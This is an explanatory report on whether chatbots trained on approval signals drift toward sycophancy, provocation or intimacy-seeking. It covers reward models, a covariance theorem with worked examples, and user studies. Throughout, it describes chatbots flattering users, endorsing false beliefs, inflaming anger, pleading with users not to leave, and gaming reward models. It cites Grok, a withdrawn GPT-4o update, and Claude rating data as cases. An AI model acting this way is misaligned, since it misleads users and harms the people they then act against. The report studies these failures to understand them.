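# Do chatbots tuned on user approval drift toward provocation or flattery?

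## How chatbots are trained on user approval

Current chatbots start as large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to make their replies useful, safe and agreeable to read. Part of this training can draw on records of what users do, such as whether they rate a reply with a thumb or a heart, or return the next day. An approval signal is any such record that a developer takes as a sign that people liked a reply. Drift is a change in how often a chatbot shows some trait that nobody asked for, which can happen when developers train it on approval signals or use them to choose between versions.

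Suppose a user types, "My colleague presented my slides as her own in front of the whole team. She's a snake and everyone should know it." A flattering reply might say that only someone of rare talent and patience could have worked with her for so long. An inflaming reply might agree that she is a snake, add that people like her never stop until someone exposes them, and offer to draft the message to the team. A correcting reply might acknowledge that this must have hurt, ask whether the colleague could have thought the slides were shared work, and suggest speaking to her before everyone else. For emotional support, the grading rules in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reward roughly this last kind of reply, which offers another reading of the event without dismissing the feeling or endorsing blame.

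The user, still angry, might well give a heart to the flattering or the inflaming reply and close the chat after the correcting one. The same user might judge differently a week later, after sending the message and regretting it. Strangers reading the exchange in public might enjoy the inflaming reply as a good fight, and the colleague would hate it. These are guesses, but they show why it matters whose reaction the developer collects.

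### Who gives the approval

In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, the person who asked is usually the only one who sees the answer and can react to it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, contrast this with flattery between people, which often happens in meetings or classrooms where bystanders can ridicule it.

A companion app also talks to its user in private, but the user has come for company. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot partly by its capacity to meet "a user's social needs". On the Chai platform, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, argue in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that the critical thing to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Users in this setting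 show approval mostly by continuing to use the app.

Social bots are automated accounts that post or reply where an audience can read and react. The audience's reactions can easily outweigh those of the person a bot is replying to. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measures engagement on Chirper, a network resembling X on which every account is an AI chatbot, by adding up likes, views and comments, so an angry comment counts as much as a grateful one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, compared with a reverse-chronological feed. That algorithm only chose among posts people had already written, whereas a social bot trained on the same counts would write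 the posts itself.

### What each signal records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's judgment of one reply at the moment of reading, but not the reason for it. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, rude or just too long. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined failed replies from the logs of a Chinese assistant and found that long-windedness was the most common fault.

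Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, over nine weeks and some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions. In the same sessions, they counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rewording one, which suggests that most dissatisfied users try again without clicking dislike. A chatbot trained only on these ratings therefore learns from the small group of users who give them, and there is little reason to think that this group resembles everyone else.

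Hearts are rarer still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put one on about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI. Users often leave one as a way of saying goodbye, so a heart can reflect a friendly ending as much as a good answer. The model that Meta trained on these reactions was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom like being refused.

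Pairwise votes come from showing a reader two replies side by side and asking which is better. They avoid the problem of silence, at least among those who agree to vote. The votes are purely relative, so a vote for the inflaming reply over the correcting one would not show whether the user would have been content with the correcting one alone. Hong and colleagues also point out that people in ordinary use see a single reply. A compliment that goes unnoticed there may stand out beside a reply that has none, which could make readers more or less likely to vote for the reply containing it.

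Some platforms ask users to rate responses. Chai requests a rating of one to four stars for 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings are four stars. The ratings are therefore little help in telling a good reply from an excellent one, and Irvine and colleagues had more success with signals that users produce without being asked.

One of these is conversation length, which they measure as the average number of messages a user sends per session. They assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will keep talking. That is plausible for entertainment but doubtful elsewhere, because a person who has to ask the same thing four times also produces a long conversation. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view for its own assistant, that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Conversation length also changes with factors unrelated to what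 the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of artificial delay, the average fell by about 3%.

Chai also logs how often users press the button that regenerates a reply. Pressing it is closer to a complaint about a particular message, although someone playing out a story may press it only to see what else could happen.

Retention is the share of users who return after a set time. Chai looks at the thirtieth day after a person's first conversation, while Han and colleagues look at whether someone is active between days 8 and 14. Companies tend to care about retention most, but it is the hardest measure to train on. Developers cannot attribute a return visit to any one reply, and they must keep the same people on the same chatbot for the whole period to measure retention. They therefore look for quicker signals that correlate with it. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage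 points in a user's first-day ratio of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. The reactions may not cause people to return, since cheerful people may simply be more likely both to react positively and to come back. Retention also does not distinguish between reasons for returning. OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but the measure also counts people who return because they feel unable to stay away.

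### From signal to behaviour

Developers train chatbots on these scattered reactions in stages. Meta's procedure is a good example because Han and colleagues describe it in full.

One team first labelled replies from real conversations 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. A 0 could therefore mean that the user disliked the reply, or that they liked it well enough but didn't leave a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team raised the share of replies with hearts to a tenth of the dataset's one million examples.

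The developer then trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict approval. Meta's is a smaller language model that outputs a single number instead of text. It takes in up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, and training adjusts it so that its number matches the chance of a heart as closely as possible. It can then score replies that no human has seen, so the developer no longer has to wait for someone to press a button. But the chatbot is now trained on an estimate of what people like, and replies can earn reward through errors in that estimate as readily as through real quality. Raising the measured reward without delivering what it was meant to represent is called reward hacking.

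Developers can collect feedback from users without rating buttons. Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of further messages. At the lowest threshold, any further message from the user counted as success, even an insult.

The developer can then use the reward model to train the chatbot by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Before training on approval, the chatbot already gives every possible reply some probability, and this starting distribution is called the base policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Meta's version generates four candidate replies, uses the best-scoring one for the update, and repeats this over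 thousands of steps, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the base policy.

Approval is rarely the only reward. Meta combined scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Raising the weight on hearts or loosening the penalty increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model toward replies with a high reward.

The alternative, best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot writes several replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Chai used four replies per message. If a chatbot writes an inflammatory reply to the angry message one time in ten, and the reward model always scores that reply highest, the user will see it about one time in three with four drafts and about four times in five with sixteen. The original rate returns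 if the reward model is switched off, whereas a habit learned through a weight update stays in the model wherever it runs.

Companies also choose between whole models. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to different versions of the product and compare the results. OpenAI says the data it reviews before a release includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A flattering version could win such a comparison even if it had not been trained on any approval signal.

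Training a bot on approval differs from letting it read its past scores. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, simulated a social network in which AI agents like or dislike one another's posts. Before each round, an agent's prompt shows it the recent posts and the reward it earned last time, which it uses to plan its next moves. It may well adapt, but only through the text in its prompt, because its weights stay fixed. Chirper's accounts work in a similar way. People create them with a short description, and the platform then supplies brief summaries of whether past encounters with another account went well or badly, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026). Experiments like these show what a model does when it can see its score, but they are weak evidence about what months of training on that score would do.

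A bot can also be engaging because someone told it to be. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, posted a series of offensive replies. An explanation then appeared on its account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes to the team behind the bot. The team blamed several lines in the bot's instructions, one of which asked it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". By that explanation, the replies came from instructions that an engineer could delete, and need not have involved a reward model. Such behaviour is the result of clumsy design and does not count as drift. From outside, though, a provocative bot looks much the same whether training, a prompt or an instruction made it provocative.

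### Agreement, flattery, provocation and intimacy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. The ordinary word implies a motive. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe someone who praises the powerful to get something out of them. A chatbot has no such personal ambition, and Du and colleagues attribute its sycophancy to training data, objectives and design choices that favour agreement. Sycophancy in chatbots therefore has to be judged by what the reply does, whatever its cause.

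Agreement is the form of flattery that researchers find easiest to define. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic when the model echoes a user's claim instead of giving the answer it otherwise would have. This works for arithmetic, but there is no answer key for whether a user's colleague is untrustworthy. In such cases, it helps to separate sympathy from agreement. The grading instructions in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) have separate questions for whether a reply shows understanding of the person's feelings and whether it accepts their framing of the problem. A reply that corrects the user's view of the colleague can show that understanding without accepting the framing.

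Flattery is praise that exceeds what the person or their work merits. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) judges the excess against the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the person who made it. Warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but are absurd for an engineer. The paper also distinguishes praise, such as "That is a brilliant insight", from emotional validation, such as "I understand why you feel that way", which doesn't evaluate the person or their work. A chatbot can flatter someone while contradicting them, or agree with them without praising them.

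Provocation is content that stirs anger, hostility or outrage in readers. It is broader than rage bait because a model can drift into provocation without anyone designing it to provoke. Oxford University Press' *And the Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is…* (2025) defines rage bait as content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", usually for traffic.

Intimacy-seeking is behaviour that invites emotional closeness or makes it harder for a user to leave. If a user told a companion chatbot about the stolen slides, it might say that only it truly understands them and ask them not to go yet.

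A single reply can be both sycophantic and provocative. The inflaming reply is sycophantic because it agrees with the user about the colleague, and provocative because it feeds the user's anger. OpenAI described a similar overlap in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, whose replies were aimed at pleasing users by "validating doubts" and "fueling anger" as well as by flattery. Whom a reply provokes also depends on its audience. In private, the inflaming reply provokes the user it agrees with. Posted under the colleague's name on a public network, it would please the user but enrage the colleague's friends, and every angry response would count as engagement.

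## When training for approval strengthens a trait: the theory

Training on approval need not always increase sycophancy, because a reward model fitted to people's judgments can favour agreement on one prompt and correction on another. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition for when training a chatbot with such a model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does increase it. Training makes agreement with a false claim more common if, among the replies the chatbot could already write beforehand, those that agree tend to score higher than those that correct the claim. If they tend to score lower, agreement becomes rarer.

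### The covariance formula

Take a single prompt in which the user states something false. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for a reply y. Training looks for new reply probabilities that make the average reward as high as possible, minus a charge for moving away from the base policy. The charge is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β makes moving cheap, so β stands for the optimisation pressure. This problem has an exact solution:

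new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. A reply that has zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

Now let g(y) record how strongly a reply shows some trait, for instance 1 if it agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of g equals the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the average before training gives the theorem:

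change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the base policy, meaning the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when replies that show more of the trait tend to have a larger e^(βr). Since Z is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether the trait becomes more or less common.

With only two groups of replies, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of base replies that agree, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among them, and m₀ the same average among the replies that correct. Then:

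change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose 20% of the base model's replies agree with the false claim and score 0.5 each, while the rest correct it and score 0. The reward tilt, meaning the average reward of replies with the trait minus the average reward of those without it, is then 0.5. With β at 2, m₁ is e¹, or 2.72, and m₀ is 1, so Z is 1.34. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, so agreement rises from 20% to about 40%. If agreeing replies score −0.5 instead, the tilt is −0.5, m₁ is 0.37, and agreement falls to about 8%.

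When pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × tilt. This approximation depends on the rewards only through each group's average. The table compares it with the exact result for the case where all replies within a group have the same score.

| Agreement before | Reward tilt | β | Agreement after | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
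| 20% | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The last row shows the effect of p(1 − p), which is largest when the base policy shows the trait half the time and almost zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a chatbot that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

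Under strong pressure, the average tilt can predict the wrong direction of change, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to the few replies with the highest scores. Suppose that every correcting reply scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0 except for one in twenty, written in a charming style, which scores 5. The tilt is −0.75, against agreement. Agreement falls from 20% to 18% at a β of 0.2, but rises to about 43% at a β of 1, with nearly all of it in the charming style. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections reduce agreement even though the average tilt favors it. A developer who measures only average rewards could miss either effect.

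Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, where N is the number of drafts:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of base replies that score no higher than y. A draft reaches the user only if the other N − 1 drafts all score no higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N drafts can be the winner. The formula depends only on how replies rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If every agreeing reply outscores every correcting one, however slightly, the user sees agreement whenever at least one draft agrees. With four drafts from a chatbot that agrees 20% of the time, that happens 59% of the time. If every agreeing reply ranks below every correcting one, the user sees agreement only when all four drafts agree, which happens about once in 600 attempts.

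### How votes produce a tilt

Optimisation pressure can magnify a tilt but cannot create one, so the tilt has to come from the reward. When developers fit a reward model to pairwise votes, they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one reply beats the other:

probability that y beats y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to winning 62% of the time. A modest preference among voters, 62 votes in 100 for the agreeing reply, is therefore enough to produce the doubling of agreement in the worked example.

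Votes between two agreeing replies, or two correcting ones, give no direct evidence of which kind people prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, with one reply of each kind, and average the log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the reward tilt. Real preferences may not fit, and the paper gives a four-reply counterexample where the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. The two must still have the same sign if the bias toward agreement is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

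Training can tilt a model away from agreement even when agreeing replies win most votes. The direction depends on the average log-odds of winning, which a heavy defeat lowers far more than a narrow win raises. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mildly supportive and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority for agreement.

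However, in this example, where all corrections score the same, training reduces agreement only while β is below about 0.1. At a β of 2, agreement rises from 20% to about 34%. The grovelling replies almost disappear, but the mildly agreeable ones, which voters prefer to corrections, increase by more. An evaluation that measures only blatant flattery would show an improvement.

The bias is also relative to the user, because it favors whatever position the prompt conveys. It can favor agreeing with a person who thinks a policy is a disaster and also with one who thinks it is a triumph. Balancing the political views in the training data does nothing to remove it.

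Raters might vote for a reply that agrees with a user's false belief for more than one reason. They may prefer the more supportive or face-saving reply without sharing the belief. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that replies matching a user's beliefs win more votes even after allowing for truthfulness. Raters may also hold the false belief themselves and vote for what seems true. For this second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. Someone who writes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon probably believes it, but a stranger rating the answers may not.

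Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, but it matters for private chats, where the person who wrote the prompt also gives the thumbs, hearts and votes. If the conjecture is right, a company that replaced hired raters with its own users would push its chatbot further toward agreement, even if nothing else changed. Comparing the two groups of raters would be fairly easy, since a second group would only need to rate the same replies.

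### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In the other, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models and compared the two groups' average scores.

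The average favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across test sets and reward models. These questions have known answers, so that is a large share of prompts on which to reward a wrong one, though the average favoured correction on most prompts. The figure does not account for how strongly the average favoured agreement or correction on each prompt, so it does not show whether training on all of them would raise or lower agreement overall.

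The use of instructed replies is a weakness of this measurement. The theorem concerns replies that the base policy would write without such instructions, and a model told to endorse a mistake may do so more clumsily or more effusively than it otherwise would. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt, had a different model write N ordinary replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best one. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a tilt toward agreement and fell on the others.

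Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because selecting by reward must favour whatever is rewarded. But the experiment also shows that a tilt measured on one model's staged replies carries over to another model's natural ones, which would make it a usable warning before training. The paper also compares one chatbot before and after reinforcement learning and finds more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the theory but is only a single comparison.

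### Does preference data always favour agreement?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a much stronger claim, that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on positive preferences. Cheng argues that which response is better depends on the user's purpose and knowledge, and on accuracy, tone, length and much else, all of which affect one another. The rater has to reduce these to one binary choice, which loses most of the detail. The choice still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is a simple surface feature that tends to accompany perceived quality. More votes would lose the same detail, so Cheng concludes that no number of them can remove the problem.

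Cheng would rather ask people what is wrong with a reply. A rater can check separately for factual errors, contradictions and breaches of a safety rule, and each prohibition rules out more replies without allowing any that an earlier one ruled out. As support, Cheng cites work in which penalising wrong mathematical reasoning, without rewarding correct reasoning, matched standard reinforcement learning. Cheng's is a position paper and contains no new experiments.

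Shapira and colleagues' theorem doesn't support such a strong claim. Whether pairwise votes favour agreement depends on how people vote. If raters reliably notice the false claim and prefer the correction, the same method tilts against sycophancy. The measurements are consistent with this, since the public reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts.

Switching from praise to complaints does not help by itself either. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the formula's result, because the constant cancels against Z. Lowering the score of every correction by 0.5 therefore has the same effect as raising the score of every agreeing reply by 0.5. A user who gives a thumbs-down to each unwelcome correction trains the chatbot to agree.

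Cheng's argument about what raters should check is stronger. Raters' liking for agreement is less likely to affect their answer to a question such as "Does this reply endorse a false statement?" than their choice of an overall favourite. Shapira and colleagues come fairly close to this view when they describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences and see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules. However, much of a chatbot's flattery is a matter of tone, and Cheng accepts that tone, like helpfulness and creativity, may be hard to define through prohibitions.

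### Outrage and intimacy

The covariance formula holds for any trait with a bounded score, so g can mark a reply as provocative or intimacy-seeking instead of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement, so the formula's predictions for the other two traits still need evidence.

The tilt toward provocation can be positive or negative, depending on whose reactions go into r. If inflammatory posts draw more comments, a reward that counts comments has a positive tilt, while a reward based on what the post's target thinks of it would have a negative one.

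Training can also make provocation more common without rewarding it, if provocation tends to accompany something that is rewarded. Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example, which agrees with the user 20% of the time, inflames the user's anger in half of its agreeing replies and none of its correcting ones. The reward is 0.5 for agreement, with nothing extra for inflaming. At a β of 2, agreement doubles to about 40%, and inflaming replies double with it, from 10% to about 20%. A developer could therefore find no preference for outrage in the reward model and still end up with a more inflammatory chatbot.

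A similar calculation applies to intimacy. Chai labeled a reply as engaging if the user sent further messages, so a plea not to leave could earn that label by drawing an apology and another goodbye. How common such pleas would become depends on how common they already are. A chatbot that makes them in 1% of its farewells would reach only 2.7% with a tilt of 0.5 and a β of 2, and would need a tilt of about 2.1 to reach 40%. One that plays a devoted partner may start far higher, so even a modest tilt could add many more percentage points. Developers of companion apps partly determine the base policy, since they choose the character the chatbot plays.

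These examples treat the user as fixed. The formula reweights replies to a given prompt, which may contain a whole conversation, but it doesn't account for how replies change people over time. A chatbot that makes its users angrier or lonelier also changes the messages they later send it. Approval measured on those messages could favor a trait more or less than before.

### How real training differs

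The theorem describes an ideal endpoint, where training has found the exact best probabilities for each prompt. The part about votes also assumes a reward model with unlimited data and the freedom to give any reply any score. Real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, which leaves room for reward hacking, and real training stops early and works within the limits of the model. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such departures could change the predicted drift. The formula for best-of-N selection describes that procedure exactly, so it doesn't need the assumption about training, but the procedure still inherits the reward model's errors. Shapira and colleagues also use the theorem to derive a penalty on agreement, whose reliability depends on being able to detect agreement.

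Perhaps the most consequential assumption is that training handles each prompt separately. A chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit rewarded on one kind of question can spread to another where it isn't rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show how far a habit can spread in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that mentioned another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right.

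When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the model learned to follow suggestions only when doing so beat guessing. Applied prompt by prompt, the theorem would predict less agreement with wrong suggestions, because agreeing with them never earned a reward.

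This result suggests that people's taste for flattery is not the only possible cause. Users are presumably right about many of the things they mention in passing, so even raters who care only about accuracy would often reward agreement, and a chatbot could learn to agree as a shortcut. However, the experiment used simple sums and a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For a more capable model, working out the answer may be easier than relying on the user, at least on familiar subjects.

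Soubki and colleagues track the change with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the reply itself, the change in the average over a training step equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. In the ideal case of Shapira and colleagues, that ratio is e^(βr)/Z, and the two formulas coincide. The Price equation holds however the model reached its new probabilities, so it also covers habits that spread between prompts. Added up over the arithmetic runs, its estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint. Because the equation requires the model's probabilities both before and after the step, it can account for drift that has already happened but cannot forecast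 a whole training run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to identify which training pressures make a trait spread. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures so that researchers can test competing explanations. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what will earn reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis, with the addition that enough variety can make up for a strategy being very rare at the start. If so, varied training on user approval would favour a general habit of pleasing the rater over narrower tricks such as praising a user's poem, which works only when the user has shared one.

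## What people reward in experiments and rating records

Whether training on approval makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on which replies people approve of, and theory cannot settle that. Researchers have studied this through experiments, where participants rate replies or choose between chatbots, and through the ratings users leave during ordinary use.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an early and influential analysis, used votes that people had already cast between pairs of replies. It found that a reply was more likely to win if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Later experiments have mostly studied personal advice, where there is usually no known correct answer and a bad reply can hurt someone outside the conversation.

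### Agreement or condemnation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers. They gave each chatbot about 3,000 requests for advice and used another model to label whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

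The 49 is a difference in percentage points. Counts in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues show that, among answers that took a side, the chatbots endorsed the user 87% of the time on average, and people did so 39% of the time. That is a gap of 48 points, and it means the chatbots endorsed users more than twice as often. The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was wrong. The team chose only posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so the human figure is zero. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. According to Stanford (2026), the 49 covers both sets of questions, and it is roughly the average of the 48-point and 51-point gaps.

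However, the 87% excludes answers that took no side, which made up most of the answers to the general questions. As a share of all answers, explicit endorsement falls to about 25% for the chatbots and 12% for people. The chatbots still endorse users about twice as often on average, but two of the 11 no longer clearly do so more often than people. The team tested models available in mid-2025 or earlier, which are now old.

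Chatbots can agree with users often without users liking it, so Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own life, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions were meant to be polite and empathic.

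On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. But after the conversation they were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

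In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were in the same direction, and those on how right people felt were larger. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three-quarters of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read an agreeing one.

Participants gave little sign of noticing that the agreeing chatbot was taking their side. In the preprint's analysis of their written impressions, 7% of those who used the agreeing version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical version. Users who mistake agreement for fairness may approve of agreeing answers even when they are trying to reward fair ones.

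The main weakness of these experiments is that the critical chatbot was much harsher than most people would want an adviser to be. Its instructions were to see the user's actions as "morally unacceptable". In the case of the stolen slides, it would have told the user that they were wrong to be angry, without first acknowledging the hurt and then asking whether the colleague could have misunderstood. The experiments therefore show that people prefer agreement to condemnation. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet agreement.

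### Agreement or neutral advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Their main reasons were that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who preferred the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

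This preference is large enough to matter in training. The agreeing chatbot won about 2.4 times as many choices as the average alternative. If those odds applied to single replies, they would correspond to a reward difference of about 0.88 under the Bradley–Terry model. In the theory's worked example, where β is 2, a difference of that size would raise the share of replies that agree from 20% under the base policy to about 59%. The conversion is rough because participants chose between whole chatbots after three turns with each, and they talked only about personal situations.

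A separate experiment with 391 participants suggests that people were rewarding emotional support and validation more than advice. Participants rated the agreeing chatbot about half a standard deviation higher than the neutral one on emotional support, and about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on making them feel validated and recognising their strengths. The two chatbots scored nearly the same on practical advice and new perspectives. An overall rating would mix these qualities, so the more comforting chatbot could score higher without giving better advice.

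The experiments don't clearly show whether people wanted agreement or sympathy. To make the neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues generated an ordinary reply and then had a model remove any validating or affirming language. That step may have removed some sympathy along with the agreement, even though all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone. A fairer comparison would be a chatbot that says "I understand why you feel that way" but doesn't endorse the user's view of the colleague. Neither team tested a chatbot designed to do this, so the experiments probably overstate how much approval a developer would lose by removing agreement alone.

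### Ratings left in ordinary use

People in experiments know researchers are studying them, and they answer questions that ordinary users never see. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give Anthropic's chatbot Claude are closer to the signals companies train on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500,000 rated exchanges to examine whether people approve of conversations that could harm them.

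A conversation has what the researchers call disempowerment potential if it could leave the user with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A Claude model graded each conversation for all three. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's suspicions about surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED". In another, it labelled a user's partner as toxic or manipulative, and in a third it wrote messages that users sent unchanged to relatives or former partners. In the most common pattern behind false beliefs, the user looked for validation and Claude gave it.

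Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Some resemble the inflaming reply to the user whose colleague took the slides. One group, about judging other people, included enthusiastic support for confrontational tactics, with words such as "devastating" and "kill shot". The paper doesn't give ratings for this group separately, but it belongs to a category that users rated above average. A user in a private chat can apparently approve of a reply that makes them angrier at someone else, at least during the conversation.

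Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's moral verdicts or sent messages it wrote. Some of these users wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". The method accounts for part of this drop, because the grading model looked for expressions of regret as one of those signs. But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. They presumably didn't know the belief was false, so their ratings wouldn't reflect the harm.

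Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are limited evidence about training. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The ratings also don't measure the reward tilt, because they compare different people's conversations instead of different replies to one prompt. Someone asking about their marriage may rate more generously than someone whose code won't run, whatever Claude writes. The pattern held within every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

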